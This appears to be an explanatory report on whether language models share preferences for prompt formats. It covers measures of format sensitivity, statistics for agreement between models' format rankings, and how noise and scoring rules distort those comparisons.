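# Do language models share preferences for prompt formats, or does each model have its own?

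## What a prompt format is and what it would mean for a preference to transfer

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes which words are likely to come next. People ask it questions by writing them into the prompt, often after a few solved examples (few-shot examples) that show what sort of answer they want. The prompt format is how this text is laid out, including whether a colon follows the word "Question", whether the answer options are labelled with letters or numerals, and where the line breaks go. Changing the format doesn't change the question itself, but it can change how often the model answers correctly.

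Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) report an extreme case in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. In a task called task280, the model reads a short passage and decides whether the stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. They gave the task to LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, with one solved example in the prompt. Its accuracy was 0.043 with the format `passage:{}\n answer:{}`, where the braces mark the slots for text and `\n` is a line break. It was 0.826 with `passage {}\n answer {}`, which has a space in place of each colon. Random guessing among the four answers would score about 0.25, so with the colons the model chose wrong answers more often than it would have by guessing.

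Those two figures come from option ranking, which takes the permitted answer with the highest probability under the model. Sclar and colleagues also scored this pair of formats by exact prefix matching, which checks whether the model's output begins with the expected answer. This reversed the order, with the format without colons scoring 0.332 and the format with colons scoring 0.612. Even for one model on one task, which format is better depends on how the answers are scored.

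Whether another model would also do better on task280 without the colons matters to anyone who chooses a format with one model and keeps it after switching to another. It also matters for leaderboards that test every model with a single format. If all models do better with the same formats, a bad choice lowers every score but may leave the ranking roughly intact. If each model has its own preferences, the choice gives some models an advantage over others.

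### Format, wording and the rest of the prompt

Studies of prompt sensitivity vary several things besides layout. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), surveys the field and distinguishes work on separators, casing and spacing from work on paraphrase, in which researchers reword an instruction but keep its meaning. Changing "Passage:" to "PASSAGE -" is a format change, while changing "Classify the passage" to "Which category fits the passage?" is a paraphrase. The choice and order of few-shot examples can also change accuracy, so Sclar and colleagues kept both fixed for each task while they varied the layout.

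Prompt optimisation uses an algorithm to search for the text that scores best on a particular model, and the search may change the instruction's meaning as well as its layout. If an optimised prompt then does badly on a second model, the layout may have nothing to do with it.

Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar, a small set of rules that generates formats, to produce many layouts with the same meaning. Its basic unit is a field, which consists of a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for text. The rules can put the label in lower case, upper case or title case, or leave it unchanged. Another string, such as a line break or a double bar, joins one field to the next. If a task has answer options, each option also gets a list marker, which combines a numbering style (1, A, a, or Roman numerals) with a wrapper, as in (A), A. or [A].

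Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same labels, apart from casing. A few restrictions keep the formats natural. For instance, if the fields are all on one line, no separator may contain a line break. Separators that match in the original format must change together, and if the options change from A and B to I and II, any mention of them in the instruction changes too.

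It is easy to build such a pair by hand. Take this layout:

```
Question: Which of these animals is a mammal?
Option (A): trout
Option (B): otter
Answer:
```

Now put the labels in upper case, replace each colon with a spaced hyphen, turn (A) and (B) into [I] and [II], and join the fields with double bars:

```
QUESTION - Which of these animals is a mammal? || OPTION [I] - trout || OPTION [II] - otter || ANSWER -
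```

The two are equivalent under the grammar. Renaming "Question" as "Query" would break the equivalence, because that is a change of wording.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) uses six format components, each with between 4 and 16 possible values. For a multiple-choice task, that makes at least 4,096 (4⁶) possible formats before any restrictions. Researchers therefore test only a sample, and the sample size affects what they find.

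### Spread and format ranking

The usual measure of sensitivity is the spread: the accuracy of a model's best format minus that of its worst, on one task and one set of formats. If acc(*p*) is the model's accuracy under format *p*, then

spread = max acc(*p*) − min acc(*p*),

with both extremes taken over the formats tested. Adding formats can only widen that range. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. So a spread from 10 formats and a spread from 300 are not directly comparable.

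A format ranking orders a set of formats by one model's accuracy on one task. It is limited to one task because the better format can differ between tasks. Among the single changes that Sclar and colleagues list, changing the labels from upper to lower case raised accuracy from 0.614 to 0.714 on a task with comments, while on a task with passages, upper case beat title case by 0.441 to 0.372. "This model does better with capitals" would therefore be too broad a claim to transfer to another model.

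A ranking also averages over test questions, so it can hide a lot of variation from one question to the next. Sadrieh compared prompt templates with different phrasing on four models from two families and found that one template was rarely the best or worst for every question. On average, the interaction between template and question accounted for 54% of the variability. The templates differed in wording, but the same pattern could hold for layout.

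In this report, saying that a model prefers one prompt format to another means only that its accuracy is higher with the first, not that the model likes it more.

### How large the effect is in recent models

The best-known figure, now dated, is a gap of 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats for LLaMA-2-13B, which Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023. Their typical gaps were much smaller. With 10 random formats per task, the median spread across models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points. With 320 formats, it was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B under option ranking and 6.4 for GPT-3.5 under exact prefix matching. Under option ranking, only about 11% of single changes to a format moved accuracy by 5 points or more, which makes task280 a very unusual case.

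Seleznyov and colleagues made the broadest of the later comparisons. They tested eight models of roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with up to 1,000 questions from each task. Every model saw the same two solved examples in the same order. On a subset of 10 tasks, they also tested two much larger systems, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The average spreads there were 19.0 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. The two large models still showed gaps of 8 to 10 points on individual tasks.

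GPT-4.1 scored 0.624 on these tasks, barely above Qwen 2.5 7B at 0.605, but its spread was about a sixth as large, so higher accuracy does not explain the difference in spread. Seleznyov and colleagues suggest that scale makes models less sensitive to format, but their large and small models come from different developers and differ in much besides size, and the comparison covers only ten tasks.

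There is also evidence against the scale explanation. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator between few-shot examples and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, accuracy varied by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B was no steadier than the 8B model, and it varied more on a test of common-sense questions. GPT-4o ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign, but its mean over all 30 characters was 69.3%, so a few very bad separators account for much of the spread.

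Measurements from 2026 cover newer models but define format more loosely. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint without peer review, Eliav (2026) gave five models a long invented reference work and asked them to recall facts from it. The text came as markdown, plain lines, prose or tables. The prose version rewrites the facts as sentences, so the test varies wording as well as layout. Up to about 64,000 tokens (word fragments), format made almost no difference, but recall was between 98% and 100%, which left hardly any room for a difference to show. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% of the facts from plain lines and 82% to 87% from the other versions, a gap of 48 points between the best and worst formats. Claude Sonnet 5 had a gap of 20 points at 512,000 tokens, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had one of 7. Each accuracy is based on 60 answers to 20 questions, so a gap of 7 points is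 four answers and could easily be chance, unlike one of 48 points.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, found an even wider range among four somewhat older models. Averaged over seven tasks, the gap between the best and worst of five "wrappers" was 2.4 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and 76.3 for Microsoft's Phi-4. But Phi-4's gap comes mostly from replies that the scoring program couldn't read. The wrappers contain different instructions about the output. One wrapper requires a bare JSON object (JSON is a strict notation for structured data), and Phi-4 usually opened its reply with a markdown code marker. The program could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies to that wrapper and marked the rest wrong.

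For comparison, *Brittlebench* (2026) tests changes in wording. Paraphrases, assigned personas and emotional appeals lowered GPT-5's average score over six benchmarks by 4.0 to 4.8 points, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.6 to 1.6. These drops are measured from a baseline prompt rather than between the best and worst prompts.

On ordinary short questions, the spread for a strong recent model seems likely to average a few points, though it may be much larger on occasional tasks. This is a guess based mainly on systems from 2024 and 2025, because none of these studies has run the full grammar on the newest models.

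### Equal sensitivity, different preferences

None of these spreads shows which formats a model does well with. Three invented models make the difference plain:

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Model C | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

A and B are equally sensitive but have opposite rankings. Someone who picked Format 1 for A and kept it for B would be using B's worst format. A and C have the same ranking, but the choice hardly matters for C. So the finding that Llama 3.1 70B is as sensitive as the 8B model doesn't show whether the same separators hurt both.

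Format transfer is the degree to which one model's ranking of prompt formats, or just its best or worst formats, predicts another's. Two models might have the same worst formats but different best ones. A user could then use one model's results to avoid bad formats for the other, but not to find its best format.

How much a case of transfer means depends on which models are being compared, because some have far more in common than others:

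- Models from different developers usually differ in training data, design and later tuning. Agreement here would be the most surprising.
- Different sizes of one model often share a developer, a recipe and much of their data. If their rankings match, a cheap small model could be used to choose formats for an expensive large one.
- A base model has learned only to predict text, and its tuned counterpart has had further training to follow instructions. Comparing them shows whether tuning rearranges the ranking it started from.
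- Successive versions are what users actually face when a provider replaces a model, often with little public information about what changed in between.
- Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different points in a single training run. They share a starting point and a history, so they can show when a preference appears and whether it lasts.

Sclar and colleagues found only weak agreement on formats between the models they compared. There are two broad ways to interpret this result, or the opposite one. One is that format effects have a shared cause. Models learn from overlapping collections of human text in similar ways, so a layout that makes the task harder for one should tend to make it harder for others. The other is that a model's ranking of formats is largely an accident of its own training, such as the random numbers it started from, the order in which it saw its data, and the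 mix of documents. Another run of the same recipe might then have produced a different ranking.

Both readings allow some agreement between closely related models, since an accident early in training can survive into later checkpoints and tuned versions. They differ on models trained separately, which we should expect to agree more than chance only if their preferences have a shared cause. Both readings can also be partly true, if some formats are bad for nearly every model and the ranking of the rest differs from model to model.

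## How agreement between models' format rankings is calculated

Suppose that two models do badly with the same prompt formats but rank the good ones differently. Whether they agree then depends on the measure. Here is an invented case with two models, X and Y, and six formats on one task:

| Format | X accuracy | X rank | Y accuracy | Y rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.70 | 4 |
| F2 | 0.78 | 2 | 0.71 | 3 |
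| F3 | 0.76 | 3 | 0.72 | 2 |
| F4 | 0.74 | 4 | 0.73 | 1 |
| F5 | 0.55 | 5 | 0.50 | 5 |
| F6 | 0.45 | 6 | 0.40 | 6 |

Both models do worst with F5 and F6, and they rank the other four formats in opposite orders. For now, we assume the accuracies are exact, although on a real test gaps of one or two points could easily be noise.

All the measures below compare formats within a single task, and researchers then average over tasks if they have several. If they pooled raw accuracies from different tasks instead, the models' accuracies would correlate even if the models shared no format preferences, because most models score higher on easy tasks than on hard ones.

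### Order preservation and Kendall's tau

The simplest approach is to take the formats two at a time and check whether both models put them in the same order. Order preservation, which I'll write as *c* in the formulas, is the share of pairs for which they do:

*c* = pairs in the same order / all pairs.

Six formats make 15 pairs. X and Y disagree on the six pairs drawn from F1 to F4 and agree on the nine that include F5 or F6, so *c* is 9/15, or 60%. Two unrelated models would agree on half the pairs on average, so the chance value is 50%.

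Kendall's tau is the same count on a different scale:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Tau runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and 0 is the value expected by chance. For X and Y, it is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20. If there are no ties, tau = 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the share of format pairs that both models rank in the same order. Sclar and colleagues report order preservation of 56% to 61% for their three pairs of models, which would give a tau of only 0.12 to 0.22.

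With few formats, unrelated models often agree on well over 50% of pairs. Six formats have 720 possible orders, and 259 of them agree with X's order on at least nine of the 15 pairs. An unrelated model would therefore reach 60% agreement more than a third of the time. With 30 formats, it would reach 60% about 6% of the time, and averaging over many tasks narrows the range of chance agreement further.

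Ties make *c* harder to interpret. Suppose Y scored 0.72 with each of F1 to F4. Y would no longer reverse any of X's preferences, but only nine of the 15 pairs would keep their order, so *c* would still be 60%. Tau, calculated from the pair counts, would rise from 0.20 to 0.60. Leaving out the tied pairs would raise *c* to 100%. Ties are common when a test has few questions, so it matters how a study counts them.

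Order preservation also weights every pair equally, whether the two formats are one point apart or thirty. Sclar and colleagues therefore counted, in addition, how often a second model reversed the first one's preference by at least *d* points. All six of Y's reversals are of three points or less, so none would count with *d* set at 5.

### Spearman's correlation

Spearman's correlation compares the position of each format in the two rankings. If *d* is now the difference between a format's two ranks and *n* is the number of formats, then without ties

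rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

For X and Y the rank differences are −3, −1, 1, 3, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 20, so rho = 1 − 120/210 = 0.43. Like tau, rho runs from −1 to 1 and has a chance value of 0, but the two aren't interchangeable, since the same pair of rankings has a rho of 0.43 and a tau of 0.20.

All of this positive correlation comes from F5 and F6. Without them, rho would be −1. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) raise this problem in *Mind Your Format*, noting that Spearman's correlation can increase because models rank the poor templates alike. They wanted to know whether a good template for one model would be good for another, so they used top-k overlap as their main measure and put Spearman's correlation in an appendix.

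Leaving out the bad formats makes sense when the goal is to find the best one. It makes less sense when the question is whether format effects have a shared cause, because it discards any evidence that two models fail with the same formats, a similarity that needs explaining.

The Pearson correlation uses the accuracies themselves instead of their ranks, and for X and Y it is 0.98. Both models lose so much accuracy with F5 and F6 that the small reversals among the other formats barely lower the correlation. The same twelve accuracies therefore give correlations of 0.20, 0.43 and 0.98, depending on the method.

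### Top-k overlap

Top-k overlap compares only the formats at the top of each ranking. If *s* is the number of formats that appear in both models' top *k*, then the intersection over union, or IoU, is

IoU = *s* / (2*k* − *s*).

The IoU runs from 0, when the two sets share no formats, to 1, when they are identical. The same two rankings can score 0 or 1 depending on the cutoff *k*. X's two best formats are F1 and F2, and Y's are F4 and F3, so the IoU for *k* = 2 is 0. For *k* = 3, the sets share F2 and F3 out of four formats in total, so the IoU is 2/4 = 0.5. For *k* = 4, the sets are identical and the IoU is 1.

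Voronov and colleagues used *k* = 10 with 30 random templates. Their templates combine separators and field labels with short phrases such as "It was {}", so they vary in wording as well as layout. They chose ten because the tenth-best template reached about 90% of the best one's accuracy on average. This held on SST-2 and AGNews, but accuracy fell faster down the ranking on their other two tasks, DBPedia and TREC. On those two, a template in both models' top tens could therefore be clearly worse than the best one. Where accuracy falls slowly, the eleventh-best template may be almost as good as the tenth but still counts as a miss.

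Two sets can also overlap by chance. If each set contains a share *p* of all the formats, the expected IoU of two independent sets is about *p*/(2 − *p*), a special case of a formula that *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* proves. That is 0.05 for the top tenth, 0.20 for the top third and 0.33 for the top half, so values for different cutoffs aren't comparable without adjusting for chance. The formula is rough for very small sets. For the top two of six formats, the exact average is 0.24, while the formula gives 0.20.

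For the top ten of 30, two random sets share 3.3 formats on average. The probability of sharing more follows from counting the ways to draw ten formats from 30:

| Formats shared | IoU | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 17% |
| 6 | 0.43 | 4% |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.5% |

Voronov and colleagues note that few of their model pairs have an IoU above 0.5 and conclude that templates generally transfer poorly. But an IoU above 0.5 requires at least seven shared templates, twice the number expected by chance. Two models that share six have an IoU of 0.43, and they already agree more than about 96% of unrelated pairs would.

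An IoU above 0.5 also requires a strong correlation between the two models' accuracies across formats. If those accuracies follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the models' top tens would share about 5.5 formats on average, for an IoU just under 0.4. With a correlation of 0.7, they would share about 6.6, and the IoU would still be slightly below 0.5. Two models can therefore have related preferences even when their IoU is below 0.5, though several formats in one model's top ten will be missing from the other's.

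The probabilities in the table assume that each format is a separate draw, but formats share parts. Suppose that 30 formats use three field labels, with ten formats for each label, and that the label alone decides which ten a model does best with. Two unrelated models would do best with the same label a third of the time and share all ten formats, and otherwise they would share none. The average overlap would still be 3.3, but a perfect overlap would be common instead of practically impossible. *Identifying the Degree of Gene Reuse During Repeated Adaptation*, a paper on comparing sets of genes, warns of the same problem with genes that work together. Real formats won't be this extreme, but the true chance of a large overlap is probably higher than the table suggests. The same applies to the chance ranges for the other measures.

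### Kendall's W

The measures so far compare two models at a time. Kendall's W summarises how far any number of models agree on one ranking. Add up the ranks that each format receives from all the models, and let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. With *m* models and *n* formats,

W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

In the invented example, F1 to F4 each have a total of 5, F5 has 10 and F6 has 12. The mean is 7, so *S* = 4 × 4 + 9 + 25 = 50, and W = 600/840 = 0.71. The same data gave a Spearman correlation of 0.43, so W may make the agreement look stronger than the correlation does.

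The two are linked by a simple formula. Without ties, the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of models is

mean rho = (*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1).

Unrelated models have a mean rho of about 0, which makes the chance value of W about 1/*m*. For two models that is 0.5. A given W therefore means more when it comes from more models:

| | Chance value of W | Mean rho if W = 0.3 | Mean rho if W = 0.5 |
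|---|---|---|---|
| 3 models | 0.33 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 models | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

A W of 0.3 is slightly less agreement than expected by chance for three models, whereas with ten models and enough formats it indicates modest but real agreement.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu et al., 2024) describes W as running from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, and calculates it for 15 models ranking 100 templates on each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. If the 15 models' rankings were unrelated, W would be about 0.07 by chance and, with 100 independent templates, would rarely exceed 0.09. A W that looks small on this scale can therefore be well above chance.

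They also calculated W within each model, with the 57 subjects as the rankers. This measures whether the same templates work well for a model across subjects, rather than whether models agree with each other. The W expected by chance is 1/57, or about 0.02, so the within-model figures need a different baseline from the between-model ones.

Because W is an average, it can't show which models agree. Suppose there are ten models, five from each of two developers, and that rankings are identical within a developer but uncorrelated between developers. W would be 0.5, the same as if every pair of models had a correlation of 0.44. The first case would suggest that preferences come from a developer's own training recipe, and the second that they come from something all ten models share. Distinguishing the two cases requires the separate pairwise correlations.

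### The transfer score

Someone who wants to reuse one model's format on another mainly needs to know how much accuracy they will lose. Regret measures this directly. Maia Polo and colleagues define it as the accuracy of the best template minus that of the chosen one. With X's best format, F1, Y scores 0.70, but with its own best format it would score 0.73, so the regret is three points.

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, put the result on a common scale. They wrote 20 templates for each of eight datasets, chose one template using one model, and tested it on another. The transfer score is

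100 × (accuracy with the borrowed template − mean accuracy) / (best accuracy − mean accuracy),

where all three accuracies are the second model's. The average template scores 0, the best scores 100, and one that is worse than average has a negative score. The templates include imitation dialogues and Python code, so they differ in far more than format.

Sorensen and colleagues chose templates either by accuracy on the first model or by mutual information, which measures how much the model's answer depends on the question and requires no answer key. Only choosing by accuracy isolates whether the best template carries over to another model, since a template chosen by mutual information might do poorly there because it was a bad template for the first model too.

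In the invented example, Y's mean accuracy is 0.627, so using X's best format, F1, gives Y a transfer score of 100 × (0.700 − 0.627)/(0.730 − 0.627) = 71. Y loses only three points of accuracy because its four best formats are nearly tied, even though order preservation is only 60% and the two models' top two formats don't overlap. The score also depends on the direction of transfer. When X is tested with Y's best format, F4, it loses six points of accuracy and scores 50.

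X's results were not a useful guide for Y, despite the score of 71. Y would score at least 71 with any of F1 to F4, so a random pick would do as well two times in three. The average over random picks is still 0 because F5 and F6 score −123 and −219. When a few very bad formats lower the mean, most of the others score well, so a high transfer score is weak evidence that two models share preferences. It helps to compare the score with the second model's median format as well as its mean.

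The terrible formats also affect the scale of the transfer score. If we dropped F5 and F6 from the test, Y would still lose three points by using F1, but its transfer score would fall from 71 to −100. The opposite problem arises when no template works. On WiC, one of Sorensen and colleagues' datasets, no template did significantly better than guessing with any model. The best template there is only slightly better than the mean, so tiny differences can produce large scores, and WiC counts as much as any other dataset in the average. Reporting the regret in accuracy points alongside the score would avoid both problems.

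### Which measure answers which question

Top-k overlap can also be calculated for the worst formats, which is useful to someone trying to avoid a bad format. X and Y have the same bottom two, an IoU of 1, and unrelated models would match like this only once in 15 times. With six formats, sharing the bottom two is the same as sharing the top four, so top-k overlap on the best formats also detects this agreement with *k* = 4 but misses it completely with *k* = 2.

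| Measure | X and Y | Average by chance | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order preservation | 60% | 50% | Inferring a shared cause, from the whole ranking |
| Kendall's tau | 0.20 | 0 | Inferring a shared cause, with ties handled explicitly |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.43 | 0 | Inferring a shared cause, and comparing pairs of models within a larger group |
| Kendall's W | 0.71 | 0.50 | Inferring a shared cause across many models, if read with the pairwise correlations |
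| Top-2 overlap (IoU) | 0 | 0.24 | Choosing a shortlist of formats to test on the second model |
| Bottom-2 overlap (IoU) | 1 | 0.24 | Avoiding a bad format |
| Transfer score, Y using X's best | 71 | 0 | Choosing one format and keeping it, if read with the loss in points |

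## How much of the disagreement comes from noise and scoring rules

The accuracies of the invented models X and Y were exact, but a real accuracy is measured on a limited number of test questions, and a fresh set of questions would give a slightly different result. If a researcher tested one model twice, using the same formats but different questions, the two format rankings would differ somewhat. The same noise makes two models with identical preferences seem to disagree, and they will seem to disagree more when the test has fewer questions.

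### Reliability and the correction for attenuation

Reliability is the share of the measured variation between formats that would recur on fresh test questions. It is 1 if there is no noise and 0 if the differences between formats are nothing but noise. In terms of variance (the standard deviation squared),

reliability = (measured variance − noise variance) / measured variance.

Noise pulls the correlation between two models towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. Anyone who knows both reliabilities can correct for it:

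true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability A × reliability B).

Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B with 500 formats on each of 30 tasks, using 250 questions per format. In the median task, the accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.04, which is a variance of 0.0016. For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error on 250 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 250) = 0.029, so the noise variance is 0.00084 and the reliability is about 0.48. If a second model's ranking is equally reliable, correcting for noise raises an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.30/0.48, or about 0.63, so agreement that looks weak could be fairly strong.

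If the two models had exactly the same preferences, their observed correlation would average 0.48. With normally distributed accuracies, they would put about 66% of format pairs in the same order. On 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.0145, the reliability rises to 0.78, and the models would order about 79% of pairs the same way. The 56% to 61% that Sclar and colleagues found should be compared with ceilings like these rather than with 100%.

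Reliability also depends on how much the format matters for the task. These figures again assume 70% accuracy:

| Standard deviation across formats, measured on 250 questions | Reliability on 250 questions | Reliability on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An average over tasks mixes format rankings that are nearly exact with others that are mostly noise. If two models agree only on the tasks with large format effects, the most likely reason is that their rankings on the other tasks were too noisy to show agreement.

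The correction enlarges the uncertainty along with the correlation. With ten formats on one task, a correlation of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.3. Dividing both by 0.48 gives a correlation of 0.63 with a standard error of about 0.6, so the corrected estimate is useful only when a study averages over many tasks.

All these figures overstate the noise, because researchers normally test every format on the same questions. If the sample contains many easy questions, all the accuracies go up together and the ranking stays the same. Only errors that differ between formats affect the ranking. Let *q* be the correlation, across questions, between answering correctly with one format and answering correctly with another. The noise variance that affects the ranking is then roughly 1 − *q* times the usual one. For *q* = 0.5, the reliability in the example would be 0.74 instead of 0.48, and the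 corrected correlation would be 0.41. For *q* = 0.75, they would be 0.87 and 0.35. An observed correlation of 0.30 could therefore correspond to a corrected one anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.63, depending on *q*, which can't be calculated from the accuracies alone.

### The split-half check

A split-half check measures reliability without assuming anything about *q*. It splits the test questions randomly into two halves and correlates the formats' accuracies on one half with their accuracies on the other. Within each half, all formats are tested on the same questions, so the shared error cancels as it does in the full test.

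The resulting correlation, *r*, is the reliability of a test half as long. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) gives the usual adjustment for full length, the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*).

Under the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.31 between the halves would give a reliability of 0.47 for the whole test. A single split may give an unusually high or low correlation by chance, so it is better to average over many. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), which applies the check to survey answers, uses 1,000 random splits. It also warns that the formula is only approximate for rank correlations.

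Comparing two models on the same questions can also overstate their agreement. If a format happens to suit a few of the sampled questions for both models, the correlation between them will rise, even though the advantage might disappear on new questions. The remedy is to split the questions in half and correlate model A's accuracies on one half with model B's on the other. Each model's own correlation between halves then serves as its reliability in the correction for noise.

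Sclar and colleagues give their order-preservation figures without a split-half check. But some correlations between models are so low that correcting for noise would make no difference. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found this in *The Illusion of Robustness*, where they varied irrelevant text instead of format. They put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question and measured how much this raised or lowered a model's chance of answering correctly. Across eight models, these changes had a mean correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

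There also seems to have been some consistent effect that models could have shared. For GPT-5.4 alone, different kinds of irrelevant text changed the results on some of the same questions, with a mean correlation of 0.37. Some of that correlation may be spurious, because all the changes for a question are measured against the same result without added text, and an error in that result would shift them together. The correlation is also only indirect evidence about format transfer, because it measures which questions changed rather than which format was best.

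If a model samples its answers at random, rerunning the same prompt can also change its score. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times without the added text to estimate how large a change chance alone would produce. *Brittlebench* attributes up to half of the variance in a model's correctness to changes such as typos and paraphrases, but each model answered each version of a question only once. An answer that would have changed anyway counts as an effect of the prompt, so the figure is an upper limit.

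More questions and more runs reduce all these errors, but *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that they don't reduce errors caused by the scoring rule, because the same rule applies to every answer.

### Two scoring rules, two rankings

Option ranking always produces a permitted answer, even if the model would have written something else. Exact prefix matching can mark a correct answer wrong because of how it begins.

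In Sclar and colleagues' experiments, prefix matching gave lower accuracies overall and larger spreads than option ranking. The median spread was between 12 and 28 points under prefix matching, depending on the model, and 7.5 points under option ranking. A single change to a format moved accuracy by at least 5 points 24% of the time under prefix matching and 11% of the time under option ranking.

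The scoring rule can also change how formats rank, as it did for task280, and results for task317 suggest the same. Under option ranking, adding a space after the double colon in "Passage::" and "Answer::" raised accuracy from 0.076 to 0.638. Under prefix matching, the version with the space scored 0.245 and the one without it 0.546, though the fields were on separate lines in this comparison and on one line in the first. A researcher who compared one model's option-ranking results with another's prefix-matching results could easily mistake a difference in scoring for a difference in preferences.

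Much of the variation under prefix matching comes from whether the model gives a permitted answer. Sclar and colleagues measured the share of outputs that matched any valid option, right or wrong, and correlated it with accuracy. The correlation was 0.64 to 0.76 for the two smaller LLaMA-2 models and 0.93 to 0.96 for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. For the Falcon models, a format's score depended almost entirely on how often they produced a valid answer.

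Some of this correlation is automatic, because an output can't be correct under prefix matching unless it is valid. The figures also cover 53 tasks with ten formats each, so they reflect differences between tasks as well as between formats. They don't show how strongly the two measures correlate within one task, which is what matters for ranking formats.

An invented case shows how a strict answer parser, the program that extracts answers from a model's output, can create both agreement and disagreement. Suppose that three models each answer 80% of questions correctly with every format, and that the parser's failures are unrelated to whether the answer is right. The table gives the share of replies that the parser can read and the resulting score:

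| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 100%, score 0.80 | 90%, score 0.72 | 50%, score 0.40 |
| Model Q | 50%, score 0.40 | 90%, score 0.72 | 100%, score 0.80 |
| Model R | 100%, score 0.80 | 85%, score 0.68 | 60%, score 0.48 |

P and Q have opposite rankings, while P and R agree perfectly. These rankings don't reflect how well the models answer the questions. P and R may agree only because both reply to Format 3 in full sentences. A split-half check wouldn't catch the problem, because the parser fails equally often on both halves and the rankings would look highly reliable.

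These failures matter to people whose software needs replies in a fixed form. But the ranking of formats then depends on both the model and the parser, so a better parser could change it without any change to the model.

### Flaw or artifact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work comes from scoring. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates per benchmark. The templates vary wording and layout together. For the multiple-choice tests, they differ in the instruction, the option labels and often the required reply format.

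Hua and colleagues compared conventional scoring with scoring by an LLM judge, a second language model. They gave the judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the reply, and used it to check whether the reply matched the correct answer. For multiple choice, the conventional method was option ranking, which they could apply only to the open models.

The largest difference was for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Its accuracy under option ranking ranged from 0.25, about what guessing would give, to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation under the judge was 0.005. The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, but 12 values with such a small standard deviation can't be that far apart, so this is probably a misprint for 0.017.

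Hua and colleagues also asked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. They calculated Spearman's correlation between the model rankings for each pair of templates and took the mean:

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

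The first three rows compare the same four open models under both methods. The paper's higher headline figures for the judge include the commercial models, whose lead over the open ones makes the models' ranking easier to preserve. On MATH, the conventional scoring program already recognises different ways of writing the same answer, and using the judge made almost no difference. So a conventional program can work well if it accepts every correct form.

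These correlations all compare how models rank under different templates. They don't measure format transfer, which would require comparing how templates rank under different models. The models could keep the same order because templates hardly affect scores, or because a bad template lowers every model's score by a similar amount. They would share preferences only in the second case.

Scoring with a judge may also leave too little variation between templates to show whether models share preferences. At 90% accuracy, the standard error on 1,000 questions is 0.0095, nearly twice the standard deviation that remained for Gemma, though part of that error cancels between templates. Two models could show no agreement under a judge only because the remaining differences were noise.

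The Gemma result may not apply directly to studies like Sclar and colleagues'. Several of Hua and colleagues' templates ask for the answer in a specified sentence, such as "I have chosen option [choice]", so the probability of an option immediately after the prompt may be a poor guide to the answer the model would give. Their multiple-choice templates also contain no solved examples, whereas Sclar and colleagues always included at least one, which shows the model what form the answer should take. Finally, switching from option ranking to a judge changes both how answers are obtained and how they are scored, because the model now writes a reply instead of having its probabilities compared.

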